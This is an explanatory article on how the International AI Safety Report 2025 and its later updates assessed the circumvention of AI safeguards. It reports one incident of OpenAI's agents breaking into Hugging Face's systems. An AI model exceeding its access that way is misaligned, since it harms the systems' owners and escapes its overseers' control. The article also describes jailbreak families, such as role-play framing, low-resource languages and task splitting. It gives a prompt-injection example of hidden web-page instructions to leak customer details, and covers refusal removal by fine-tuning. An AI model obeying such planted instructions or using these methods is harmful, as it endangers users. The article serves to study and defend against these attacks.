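# How the International AI Safety Report 2025 judged whether safeguards against AI misuse can be circumvented

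## What the report is and how it reached its judgements

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, translates them and writes computer code. The UK government published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. The report covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry and what techniques exist for managing those risks. These techniques include safeguards, the measures that developers use to stop a system from helping with harm.

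The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found that no current training method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. With low to moderate effort, attackers could get round the resistance that developers train into a model, and moderately skilled users could often circumvent the tools that look for harmful inputs and outputs. The evidence on the harm that might follow, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, was less complete, and the report's experts disagreed about how to interpret it. How far to trust these judgements depends partly on who made them and under what rules.

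### Mandate and authorship

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The secretariat was based in the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute.

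Ninety-six experts contributed to the report, roughly a third of them in writing roles. The contributor list comprises Bengio, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 members of a writing group, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty governments, the European Union (EU), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) each nominated one panel member. Some nominees were academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others worked for governments, among them Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the British department that issued the report. Civil society groups and companies also reviewed the work. The listed industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu.ai, but not OpenAI, whose models supply several of the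 main examples.

The UK government states that neither industry nor government influenced the content. This is true in the sense that the writers had full discretion over the text and decided which comments to adopt, but both officials and companies had the chance to comment.

"Consensus" is a poor description of the report. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work, although the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. A government could therefore nominate a panellist without endorsing the findings. The contributors also state that they continue to disagree on minor and major questions, including the effect of risk mitigations.

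The International AI Safety Report 2025 tends to say where there is agreement. For instance, it reports a broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The executive summary gives its judgement on safeguards as a plain statement of the evidence, with no mention of consensus. "An independent scientific assessment under Bengio's responsibility" describes the report more accurately than "international consensus".

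### The rules of evidence

The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Because the field moves quickly, they did not insist on peer review, and so they could draw on preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal has vetted them. They committed themselves instead to citing only high-quality sources and listed six indicators of quality:

- an original contribution that advances the field
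- comprehensive and accurate use of the existing literature
- discussion of possible objections in good faith
- a clear description of the methods, with critical discussion of why the researchers chose them
- clear statement of the limitations of those methods
- influence in the scientific community.

These criteria guide judgement. The introduction does not require a source to meet a minimum number of them, and a very recent preprint is unlikely to have had time to become influential.

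An asterisk in the reference list marks every report from a for-profit AI company, and every preprint on which at least half of the authors work for one. OpenAI's system card for its model o1, which is the company's own account of how it built and tested the model, has an asterisk. The writers describe the marking as informational and not exhaustive. It relies only on the affiliations that authors list, so it would miss a university team funded by a company. An asterisk also doesn't reduce the weight of a source, so readers have to decide for themselves how much to discount it. This matters a good deal for safeguards because, as Bengio notes, companies know far more about their systems than governments or outside researchers do, and share only limited information.

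The International AI Safety Report 2025 recommends no policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can either act early on limited evidence or wait for stronger evidence and risk acting too late. The report leaves that choice to them.

Neither the introduction nor the glossary sets a scale for words such as "often" or "likely", for instance by defining "likely" as a probability of at least two in three. The finding that moderately skilled users can often circumvent safeguards could therefore mean that most such users eventually succeed, that most of their attempts succeed, or that most safeguards have some known hole. The first can be true when the second is false. If a filter stops 99 attempts in 100 and each attempt is independent, about 63 per cent of users who try 100 times will get through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). "Low to moderate effort" is also ambiguous,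 since it could refer to minutes, money or expertise. Readers have to go to the underlying studies for anything more exact.

### The Chair's note on o3

Within weeks of the cut-off, after the writing had ended, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a personal note about them at the front of the report. The model had done much better than any earlier one on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and on some of these it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. One result was a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach.

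He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were completed. He added that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. The note covers o3's capabilities but reports no test of its safeguards. It therefore suggests that a safeguard failure could be more serious, but leaves the report's judgement on safeguards as it stood on 5 December.

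### Editions and updates

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was an interim version of the January 2025 report. It came out in May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, and its panel did not yet have an OECD member. It has a separate section headed "Differing views". The full report has no such section in its table of contents and describes disagreements in the body of the text. It also adds a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and highlights gaps in the evidence.

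Two shorter publications followed in the autumn of 2025. In the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. The update covers new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. It also records that several leading developers had released their most advanced models with additional safeguards as a precaution. The Second Key Update (Bengio, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report*) is more relevant to circumvention because it is devoted to risk management and technical safeguards. The Australian Department of Industry has both on its website, dating the *First key update* (2025) to 15 October 2025 and the *Second key update* (2025) to 25 November 2025.

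The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the second full edition on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. For this edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used evidence published before December 2025 and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects no longer have their own sections, but cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons still do. The discussion of open-weight models moved from the chapter on risks to the one on risk management.

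The institutional language also changed slightly in the 2026 report. The contributor page specifies that the panel gave only technical feedback, and the softened disclaimer states that the text "does not necessarily represent" the contributors' views. The 29 nominating countries do not include the United States. On safeguards, Bengio and colleagues write that attacks have become more difficult but that users can still "sometimes" obtain harmful outputs. Readers cannot treat the change from "often" in 2025 to "sometimes" in 2026 as a measured improvement, because the words are not tied to a scale and the two sentences do not describe quite the same thing.

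The second edition appears to be the latest full one. The Australian department still counted only two Key Updates on pages it last revised on 1 June 2026.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained mathematical core of an AI application, and a system is the product that developers build around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines the model GPT-4o with a chat window, web access and content filters. Some safeguards are part of the model, while others belong only to the system.

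Developers first train a model on a very large dataset, which gives it general knowledge. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use fine-tuning to undo that training.

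A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, if a chatbot declines to explain how to hot-wire a car, a user might ask for a film scene in which a thief teaches an apprentice to do it, and get the explanation as dialogue. One response is adversarial training, in which developers collect such prompts and train the model to refuse them, hoping that it will also resist similar ones. Another is unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from the model. A model that lacked detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens could give little help even to a user who got past its refusals.

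An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama 3.1 is an example, while OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights private. Defence in depth means layering several safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. A company might train its chatbot to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and have staff review suspicious accounts.

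Two further terms, uplift and marginal risk, concern the size of the harm. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than without it. Researchers can estimate it using harmless substitute tasks. If six in ten students complete a laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help and four in ten complete it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. If a third group did as well with a search engine as the first did with the chatbot, the chatbot would add nothing over web search, despite its 20-point uplift over no help. Much of the dispute over weapons depends on whether researchers compare AI with no help or with existing tools.

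The glossary defines most of these terms in much the same way, but it has no entries for "safeguard", "unlearning" or "uplift". Its closest entry to "safeguard" is "guardrails", which covers only constraints built into a system.

### Misuse and malfunction

The International AI Safety Report 2025 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broad effects such as job losses. Malicious use differs from malfunction in that a person intends harm. A criminal using a chatbot to write ransomware is malicious use, while a chatbot giving a patient a false answer about a medicine is a malfunction. The report also counts loss of human control over an AI system as a malfunction, even if the system appears to pursue its own aims.

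The report's categories of malfunction and malicious use can overlap. Its glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or the user intended. A jailbroken model could fit that definition, since it does what its user wants but its developer tried to prevent. The report places weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use, though, and its judgement about circumvention mainly concerns people who set out to get harmful help. A safeguard against them has to work even when they adapt, which is harder than catching a system's accidental errors.

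### Where the safeguards sit

The International AI Safety Report 2025 divides the life of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. The table lists the main safeguards against misuse by the stage at which developers apply them.

| Stage | What developers do | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gather and clean the training data | Removing dangerous material |
| Pre-training | Train the model on the data | No separate one; the model learns from what the filters let pass |
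| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for usefulness and safety | Refusal training, adversarial training, unlearning |
| System integration | Join the model to an interface and other components | Filters on users' inputs and the model's outputs |
| Deployment | Open the system to users | Limits on who may use it and for what |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Inspect use and update the system | Detecting misuse, repairing weaknesses |

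Releasing a model's weights is a separate decision from deploying it, and may be the decision that matters most for safeguards. Data filtering and fine-tuning shape the weights themselves, so their effects are present in every copy of the model. Filters, access limits and monitoring run on the developer's own computers and are not included when someone downloads the weights. The developer can also change these safeguards after release, and Bengio describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which companies keep updating prominent systems as people discover new problems. Once the weights are public, no one can recall every copy or make sure that each one is repaired.

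The same jailbreak can therefore face more safeguards in a company's chatbot than in a model downloaded to a private computer. In the chatbot, it may have to get past an input filter, the model's trained refusal and an output filter, and it may still leave a record that monitoring detects later. With the downloaded model, the only safeguard is the trained refusal, which the computer's owner can try to remove by further training.

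## Jailbreaks of models trained to refuse

In Section 3.4.1 of the International AI Safety Report 2025, which covers how reliably models trained to refuse harmful requests do so, Bengio distinguishes three properties. A system behaves safely if it avoids harmful mistakes, is robust if it does so in a wide range of circumstances, and is adversarially robust if it does so even while someone is trying to make it cause harm. A chatbot that refuses every blunt request for bomb-making instructions is safe in ordinary use, but it lacks adversarial robustness if a user can get the same instructions by asking differently.

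### How the wording changes from level to level

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives its verdict on trained safeguards in the executive summary, in the "key information" box that opens section 3.4.1, and in the body of that section. The wording differs a little each time, and it also differs from the wording in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published eight months earlier.

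| Where | On preventing harm | On the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, executive summary | Methods "have not reliably prevented even overtly harmful" outputs "in real-world contexts" | Adversaries "can typically find" inputs that weaken safeguards, with "low to moderate effort" |
| 2025 report, executive summary | No method "can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" | Adversaries "can still find new ways" round safeguards, with "low to moderate effort" |
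| 2025 report, key information | The same, with "actions" in place of "outputs" | The same, with jailbreaks as the example |
| 2025 report, body | Users "can often bypass" safeguards | "Only moderate effort"; new jailbreaks are "generally easy to find" |

The claim about prevention is narrower than it may sound, because on a strict reading of "reliably", a method that stopped 99 attacks in 100 would still fall short. The word "overtly" makes the claim stronger, because it means that the failures include clearly unsafe outputs as well as borderline ones. The switch from "outputs" to "actions" is probably loose drafting, since the two sentences are otherwise identical. The difference could matter for AI agents, which send emails and make purchases as well as write text, but the jailbreak examples in the section all concern text.

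The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes the effort needed to circumvent safeguards slightly differently in its summary and its body. The summary says "low to moderate", while the body says "only moderate" when comparing attackers with defenders and "generally easy" when discussing jailbreaks. Section 3.4.1 gives no success rate for jailbreaks and no estimate of the hours or skill they take, so it does not make these phrases more precise. It does say that researchers have no rigorous way to quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large models.

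The 2025 wording is somewhat stronger than that of the interim report. The interim report described how methods had performed in practice, stating that adversaries could "typically" reduce the effectiveness of safeguards. The 2025 report makes the general statement that adversaries can circumvent them. It also has a passage on jailbreaks, with a table of examples, that the corresponding section of the interim report lacks. However, both texts use the phrase "low to moderate effort", and the newer one does not cite a measured rise in successful attacks. The change is best read as firmer wording based on a larger body of research.

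The claim does not appear in the two-page list of key findings at the front of the 2025 report. The list states that all risk management techniques have limitations, and its example is the difficulty of explaining why a model produced a given output.

### Families of attack

Some of the jailbreaks Bengio lists disguise the request, for instance by encoding it or placing it inside another task. Others give the model a persona or show it examples of compliance. Still others use languages that were scarce in the training data, or approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation.

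These methods can work because refusal training does not erase what a model knows. Human feedback makes up only a tiny part of a model's training, and Bengio thinks it may be unable to remove harmful knowledge fully. The model learns to recognise and decline certain requests, but it can miss unfamiliar ones. This can happen without an attacker. Researchers have found that some chatbots behave harmfully more often in languages that made up little of their training text, which may leave some low- and middle-income countries more exposed.

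For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) revised the table of examples and added a method that divides a harmful task into innocuous parts. This method is harder to defend against than disguising a harmful request, which a developer can train a model to recognize. When every part is an ordinary question that a student or a mechanic might ask, a model that refused them all would be of little use.

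### Why adversarial training falls short

Developers of major systems use adversarial training, with attacks created by people or software. Bengio accepts that this makes models more robust, but only to a limited extent.

The central weakness of adversarial training is that it generally needs a specific example of a failure before it can correct that failure. A developer with a thousand role-play attacks can teach the model to resist role play, and perhaps some variations on it, but has no examples of a trick that nobody has thought of yet. Developers therefore tend to fix failures after attackers have found them. An attacker also needs only one input that works, while the developer has to deal with all of them.

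Searching for every attack in advance is not feasible, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 units of text, a message of 20 units, roughly a sentence, could take 100,000²⁰ (10¹⁰⁰) forms. Nearly all would be gibberish, but there would still be far too many meaningful ones to test. Real messages can also run to thousands of units and include images. Bengio notes that adversarially trained systems are especially vulnerable to inputs that combine text with other media.

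Developers also cannot always tell which answers to train against, because whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking and why, which they don't know during adversarial training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national responses to biological threats. The answer might help an official repair those weaknesses or an attacker exploit them.

The interim report describes some drawbacks of making models more robust to attack that section 3.4.1 of the full report does not repeat. In models that process images, greater robustness often reduces performance on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training can sometimes make a language model less resistant to attacks that were not part of the training. Developers may also decide against it when it improves worst-case performance but harms average performance, which is what most customers see.

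Researchers have proposed several ways around these limits. Software can generate more attacks, which helps, but these still cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Developers can direct training at a model's internal states rather than at particular messages, hoping to catch many attacks that have the same effect inside the model. They can also detect new attacks quickly and adapt the system to them, an approach that belongs with monitoring rather than training.

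A more ambitious proposal would replace testing with proof. In Bengio's version, designers specify which outcomes are unacceptable, a "world model" predicts the consequences of each possible action, and a verifier blocks any action that would lead to one of those outcomes. Such a system could in principle resist attacks that nobody had listed, because it would assess consequences instead of recognising wording. Nobody has yet demonstrated a guarantee of this kind that is useful in practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues add that existing proofs assume a system will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested, and that researchers cannot yet scale these proofs to large models.

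The 2025 report advises that, for now, safety training frameworks focus on finding, responding to and limiting new failures before they cause unacceptable harm. This is a more modest aim than building a model that cannot be jailbroken.

### Research on model internals

Researchers have begun to match patterns in a model's internal calculations with concepts people recognise, such as an error in computer code or a description of how to make drugs. The report treats this work, known as interpretability, as one of the main developments since the interim edition. It helped both people trying to circumvent safeguards and people trying to strengthen them.

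Defenders used the internal concepts to build new protections for image and language models, although neither kind was completely robust. Language models were also found to represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way. This matters for attackers because a safeguard that depends on a simple internal pattern is easier to defeat if they can find that pattern and interfere with it.

The section gives two accounts of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. According to its key information, progress in understanding model internals has advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner". According to the body, attackers generally keep the advantage. The two statements are compatible if the first covers only interpretability and the second covers all attacks and defences, including attacks that use only words. That is probably the intended meaning, but the section does not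 explain it. Someone who read only the key information would think the two sides more evenly matched than the body suggests.

Bengio then suggests that the balance could shift in favour of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. He expects both attacks and defences to depend increasingly on interpretability, the study of a model's internals. This would give the developer of a closed model an advantage over outside attackers, because only the developer can examine those internals.

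The strength of this argument depends on whether attackers need access to the internals of the target model. They might instead develop an attack on a model with public weights and then use it on a closed one. Bengio and colleagues recognise that this is possible, at least when the two models are similar. There is also evidence that attacks transfer between models more generally. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) took successful attacks from a large public competition and tried them on other models. Attacks that had beaten more robust models tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses.

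Keeping the internals private also doesn't stop a user who succeeds through conversation alone. Defenders had also made little use of their advantage by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that interpretability was little used in production systems, whereas nearly all leading models had undergone adversarial training. The suggestion about closed models remains plausible but has little evidence so far.

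### Resistance to known methods and harm outside research

Two qualifications in section 3.4.1 deserve as much attention as the finding itself, and neither of them reached the executive summary.

According to the caption to the report's table of jailbreaks, the listed methods worked on the systems available when researchers published them, but the leading systems of late 2024 resisted most of them. It also notes that the writers composed the example answers by hand, so the table illustrates types of attack rather than recording experiments. The table therefore does not prove that any particular method still works.

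Adversarial training should produce resistance to published jailbreaks, since developers can use them as training examples. The risk therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who copies an old jailbreak will probably fail against an up-to-date system from a leading company, but someone who can devise a new one, or who uses an older, unpatched model, may well succeed. The statement that new jailbreaks are "generally easy to find" describes the experience of people who look for them, many of them researchers, so it is a much weaker guide to how a person with harmful intentions and no particular skill would fare. The 2026 edition is slightly more cautious about resistance, saying only that "many" current leading models resist most of the methods.

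As a second qualification, Bengio writes that it is unclear how widely people use jailbreaks to cause harmful behaviour outside research. A laboratory test can show that a model will produce a forbidden answer, but not how many people seek such answers for harmful purposes, whether the answers are correct, or whether the same material was already available in a library. The companies that run the systems are best placed to know how often users try to jailbreak them.

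Jailbreaks may cause harm that goes unreported, because successful misuse may leave few public traces and a user who obtained dangerous instructions would have good reason to keep quiet. But the evidence in this section concerns only the strength of safeguards. Estimating the danger also requires evidence on what attackers can do with the model's help.

### What the later editions report

According to Bengio's Second Key Update of November 2025, researchers had found ways to carry out adversarial training on a larger scale and had developed new algorithms to make models more robust, but attackers continued to devise methods that worked on new models. The update cites some evidence that safeguards are becoming cheaper to circumvent relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Its main example is inserting malicious documents into training data, and it also discusses fine-tuning.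 Neither is a jailbreak, so the evidence does not show that jailbreaks have become cheaper.

The 2026 edition reaches a similar conclusion. Developers still could not fully prevent systems from behaving in well-known and overtly harmful ways, such as giving users instructions for committing crimes. Bengio and colleagues call modern systems "persistently vulnerable" and describe progress on worst-case robustness as slow, but they also find that attacks have become more difficult. Average resistance can improve while the worst case hardly changes, because one overlooked weakness is enough to defeat a model that withstands nearly all other attacks.

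Zou and colleagues found little consistent relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionately more secure. Giving models more computing time to reason before answering helped marginally in one case and negligibly in another.

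### The ten-attempt figure

The best-known figure in the later editions comes from the Second Key Update, which reports that prompt injection attacks succeed about half the time when attackers have ten attempts. The highlights at the front attribute this to "sophisticated attackers", but the main text omits that qualification. The figure should not be quoted as the success rate of jailbreaks.

Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while it works. For example, a web page might contain a hidden command for a shopping assistant to send the customer's details to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim. The update defines prompt injection more broadly, as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, so the term also covers jailbreaks. The chart behind the figure does not separate the two.

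The chart cites Zou and colleagues through a 2025 Anthropic document. In the competition, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The organisers also calculated the success rate per session, which is higher because a session can contain several attempts. The table shows these rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and for instructions hidden in other material.

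| Aim of the attack | Direct (%) | Hidden (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Make the agent adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0 | – | 7.0 |
| Obtain prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Make the agent take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| All aims | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

Direct attacks aimed at prohibited content, the closest match to ordinary jailbreaks, succeeded in 4.8 per cent of sessions. Attacks using hidden instructions succeeded more than three times as often for the same aim. The 4.8 per cent figure combines malicious code, scams and copyrighted text, so it does not measure how often attackers could get help with weapons. It is also not reassuring in itself, because participants eventually made every model fail on every type of forbidden behaviour.

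The competition paper does not give the update's figure of one half for ten attempts. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks from the competition and tested them on 19 models. A single attempt produced violations for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attempts, most models had failed on nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results overstate what an average user would achieve. The update's lower figure probably comes from later tests that Anthropic reported, on a different range of models.

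Section 3.3 of the 2026 edition contains a similar chart for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe the success rate there as falling but still relatively high, and the section does not repeat the figure of one half. According to the captions, both charts use results that AI developers reported.

A model that resists 14 attempts in 15 would offer little protection against an attacker who can make fifty. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent. Ten attempts then all fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If an attacker given ten attempts succeeds at least once half the time, this probability is 0.5, and *p* is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7 per cent. Fifty attempts, or five sets of ten, all fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the attacker gets through about 97 per cent of the time.

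Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, because some targets are harder than others. In the extreme case, an attacker would always succeed against half of the targets within ten attempts and never succeed against the other half. The success rate would then be 50 per cent after both ten and fifty attempts. Smaller differences between targets also bring the success rate after fifty attempts below 97 per cent, provided that the attacker's chances against each target stay the same from one attempt to the next.

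Attackers also reuse attacks. Zou and colleagues found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several behaviours and models. One template succeeded on 58 per cent of behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A model that resists a template will probably resist a slightly altered copy, so the second attempt adds less to the chance of success than the formula implies. Switching to another model may not help much either if the two models share strengths and weaknesses.

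Participants in the competition received immediate feedback and could refine their approach, which would make a tenth attempt more likely to succeed than the first. On a commercial service, however, the company may notice the failed attempts and suspend the account before the fiftieth. The 97 per cent therefore illustrates how small chances accumulate, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

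## Removing safeguards by fine-tuning and from open-weight models

Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals does not need a new jailbreak for each request, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. With an open-weight model, they can do this on their own computer, where the developer cannot see them. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals, and the developer can study the jailbreak and train against it. The International AI Safety Report 2025 covers open-weight models in section 2.4 and unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, at the end of section 3.4.1.

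### What changes when users hold the weights

The International AI Safety Report 2025's main claim is that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though both can have them. The difficulty depends on the safeguard. A person who runs the model privately can leave out the content filters, but has to train the refusals away. Users with harmful aims can also fine-tune a model to do better at the harmful task.

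Section 2.4 does not estimate how much effort it takes to remove safeguards, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, reviews experiments that do. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, using less than $200 of computing. Another showed that training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that trains a model on its own documents may unintentionally damage the safeguards.

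Some newer open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking skills of two Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), safeguards rarely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, the model helped develop software exploits without refusing. These tests covered only cyberattacks, and the same models might refuse more firmly when asked about pathogens.

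### A release that nobody can reverse

Once people can download a model's weights, no one can withdraw every copy. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio thinks this stops many casual users who want an easy way to cause harm. It would not stop a determined user, because others will have kept copies. A model's size does little to prevent copying. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a USB stick. Someone reportedly leaked this model before Meta released it, and Bengio advises developers of closed models to plan for leaks too.

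Flaws in open-weight models are hard to repair for the same reason. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who built products on the old one may never install it, and anyone who finds the flaw useful won't. Licences can forbid harmful uses, and fear of legal liability may deter some people, but neither physically prevents misuse.

Developers therefore have to consider risks that nobody has found yet when deciding whether to release a model. A developer can test a model thoroughly, publish it, and learn a year later that a new fine-tuning method brings out a dangerous ability. The developer could respond by changing the service if the model were closed, but can do nothing about existing copies of an open-weight model.

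### Fine-tuning through a company's interface

People can also fine-tune some models without having the weights. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains a private version on its own computers. A table in section 2.4 puts this service between ordinary access through software and the release of weights. The first three columns below follow that table, and the fourth is an inference from where the model runs.

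| Level of access | Example in the 2025 report | What users can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Flamingo | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Hosted access | Midjourney | Use one application | Filters, monitoring, accounts |
| Access through software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Build the model into other products | Filters, monitoring, accounts |
| Fine-tuning through software | GPT-4o | Adapt the model to their needs | The same, plus a check on the training examples |
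| Open weights | Llama 3, Mixtral | Download and run the model | Nothing on copies already made |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | BLOOM | Download, run and study it under a licence | Legal terms only |
| Fully open | GPT-NeoX | Use, alter and share everything | Nothing |

The International AI Safety Report 2025 makes strong claims about the last three levels and almost none about fine-tuning through an interface. Section 2.4 lists this service and compares it to business software that customers can adapt, but does not discuss whether a customer could use it to remove a model's refusals. The section states that restrictions on fine-tuning are infeasible for open-weight models, which implies that a company offering the service can impose some.

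Customers can misuse such a fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's trained protections through the company's own fine-tuning interface. It adds that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and cannot be reversed. A company can examine the uploaded examples, test the altered model before handing it over and close the account if something looks wrong. Section 2.4 has no evidence on whether companies do this well. Its findings on open weights should not be quoted as if they applied equally to a closed model that customers can fine-tune.

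### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Refusals are easy to train away partly because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, which also helps jailbreaks work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote Jain and colleagues' (2023) explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. A little more training can then bring back a hidden ability, because the model does not have to relearn it from scratch.

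Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. Researchers first proposed it to protect privacy and copyright, for instance by making a model forget a person's medical record, and later applied it to knowledge of explosives, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some methods fine-tune the model and others edit its internal workings. Ideally, the knowledge would stay gone even if a user tried to extract it, asked in another language or fine-tuned the model a little. Bengio reports that current methods often suppress the knowledge instead of removing it. They can also damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

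Even completely removing harmful knowledge from a model might not prevent misuse. Bengio notes that the model could perhaps rebuild a harmful skill from harmless ones, much as a good chemist can work out a procedure they never read in a textbook. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that models that learn well from prompts can also regain unlearned knowledge when users put the missing facts in the prompt.

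The difference between suppressing and removing knowledge matters to anyone who tests a model before release. If a regulator set 1,000 four-option questions on dangerous biology, a model that knew nothing about the subject would get about 250 right by guessing. A model with suppressed knowledge might also score 250, and the regulator could not tell the two apart. A short round of fine-tuning might then raise the second model's score to 500 without changing the first's. Bengio raises this as a problem for governance, since a model may appear to lack an ability that someone can later reactivate.

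A better test would imitate what an attacker could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, because users can tamper with them after release. Section 3.3 of the 2025 report says that evaluators of closed models need access to a version without refusals, which companies only sometimes provide. Scores can also overstate a model's knowledge, because it may have learned only how test answers tend to be written. O'Brien and colleagues got 46 per cent on a widely used multiple-choice test of risky biology by choosing the longest answer.

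### The case for openness

Bengio weighs these risks against the considerable benefits of open weights. One estimate puts the computing cost of training Google's Gemini at $191 million, and the most expensive model may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few universities or small states could pay that, but with open weights they can adapt a finished model to a minority language or to medical notes. Open weights also let more people examine the model closely, which helps to find flaws and correct them in later releases.

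The effect on competition is less clear. Open weights help small firms that build applications, but they can also strengthen the large company that released the model, because outsiders improve its product for free and learn to work with its tools. The 2025 report gives an estimate that €1 billion invested in open source software in the EU in 2018 yielded €65–95 billion. It suggests that open-weight AI under an open source licence might have a similar effect, but this is an analogy with ordinary software, and no one had measured the effect for AI.

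AISI adds that an organisation using an open-weight model can keep its data on its own machines, and that no provider can change or retire the model. Openness may also help defenders directly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

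The same freedom to change a model's weights lets a clinic fine-tune it on its own notes and lets someone else train away its refusals. Preventing all changes would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the model. The 2025 report leaves this trade-off to governments and recommends judging releases by marginal risk. In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to monitor them and act if capabilities grew.

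### Attempts to resist tampering

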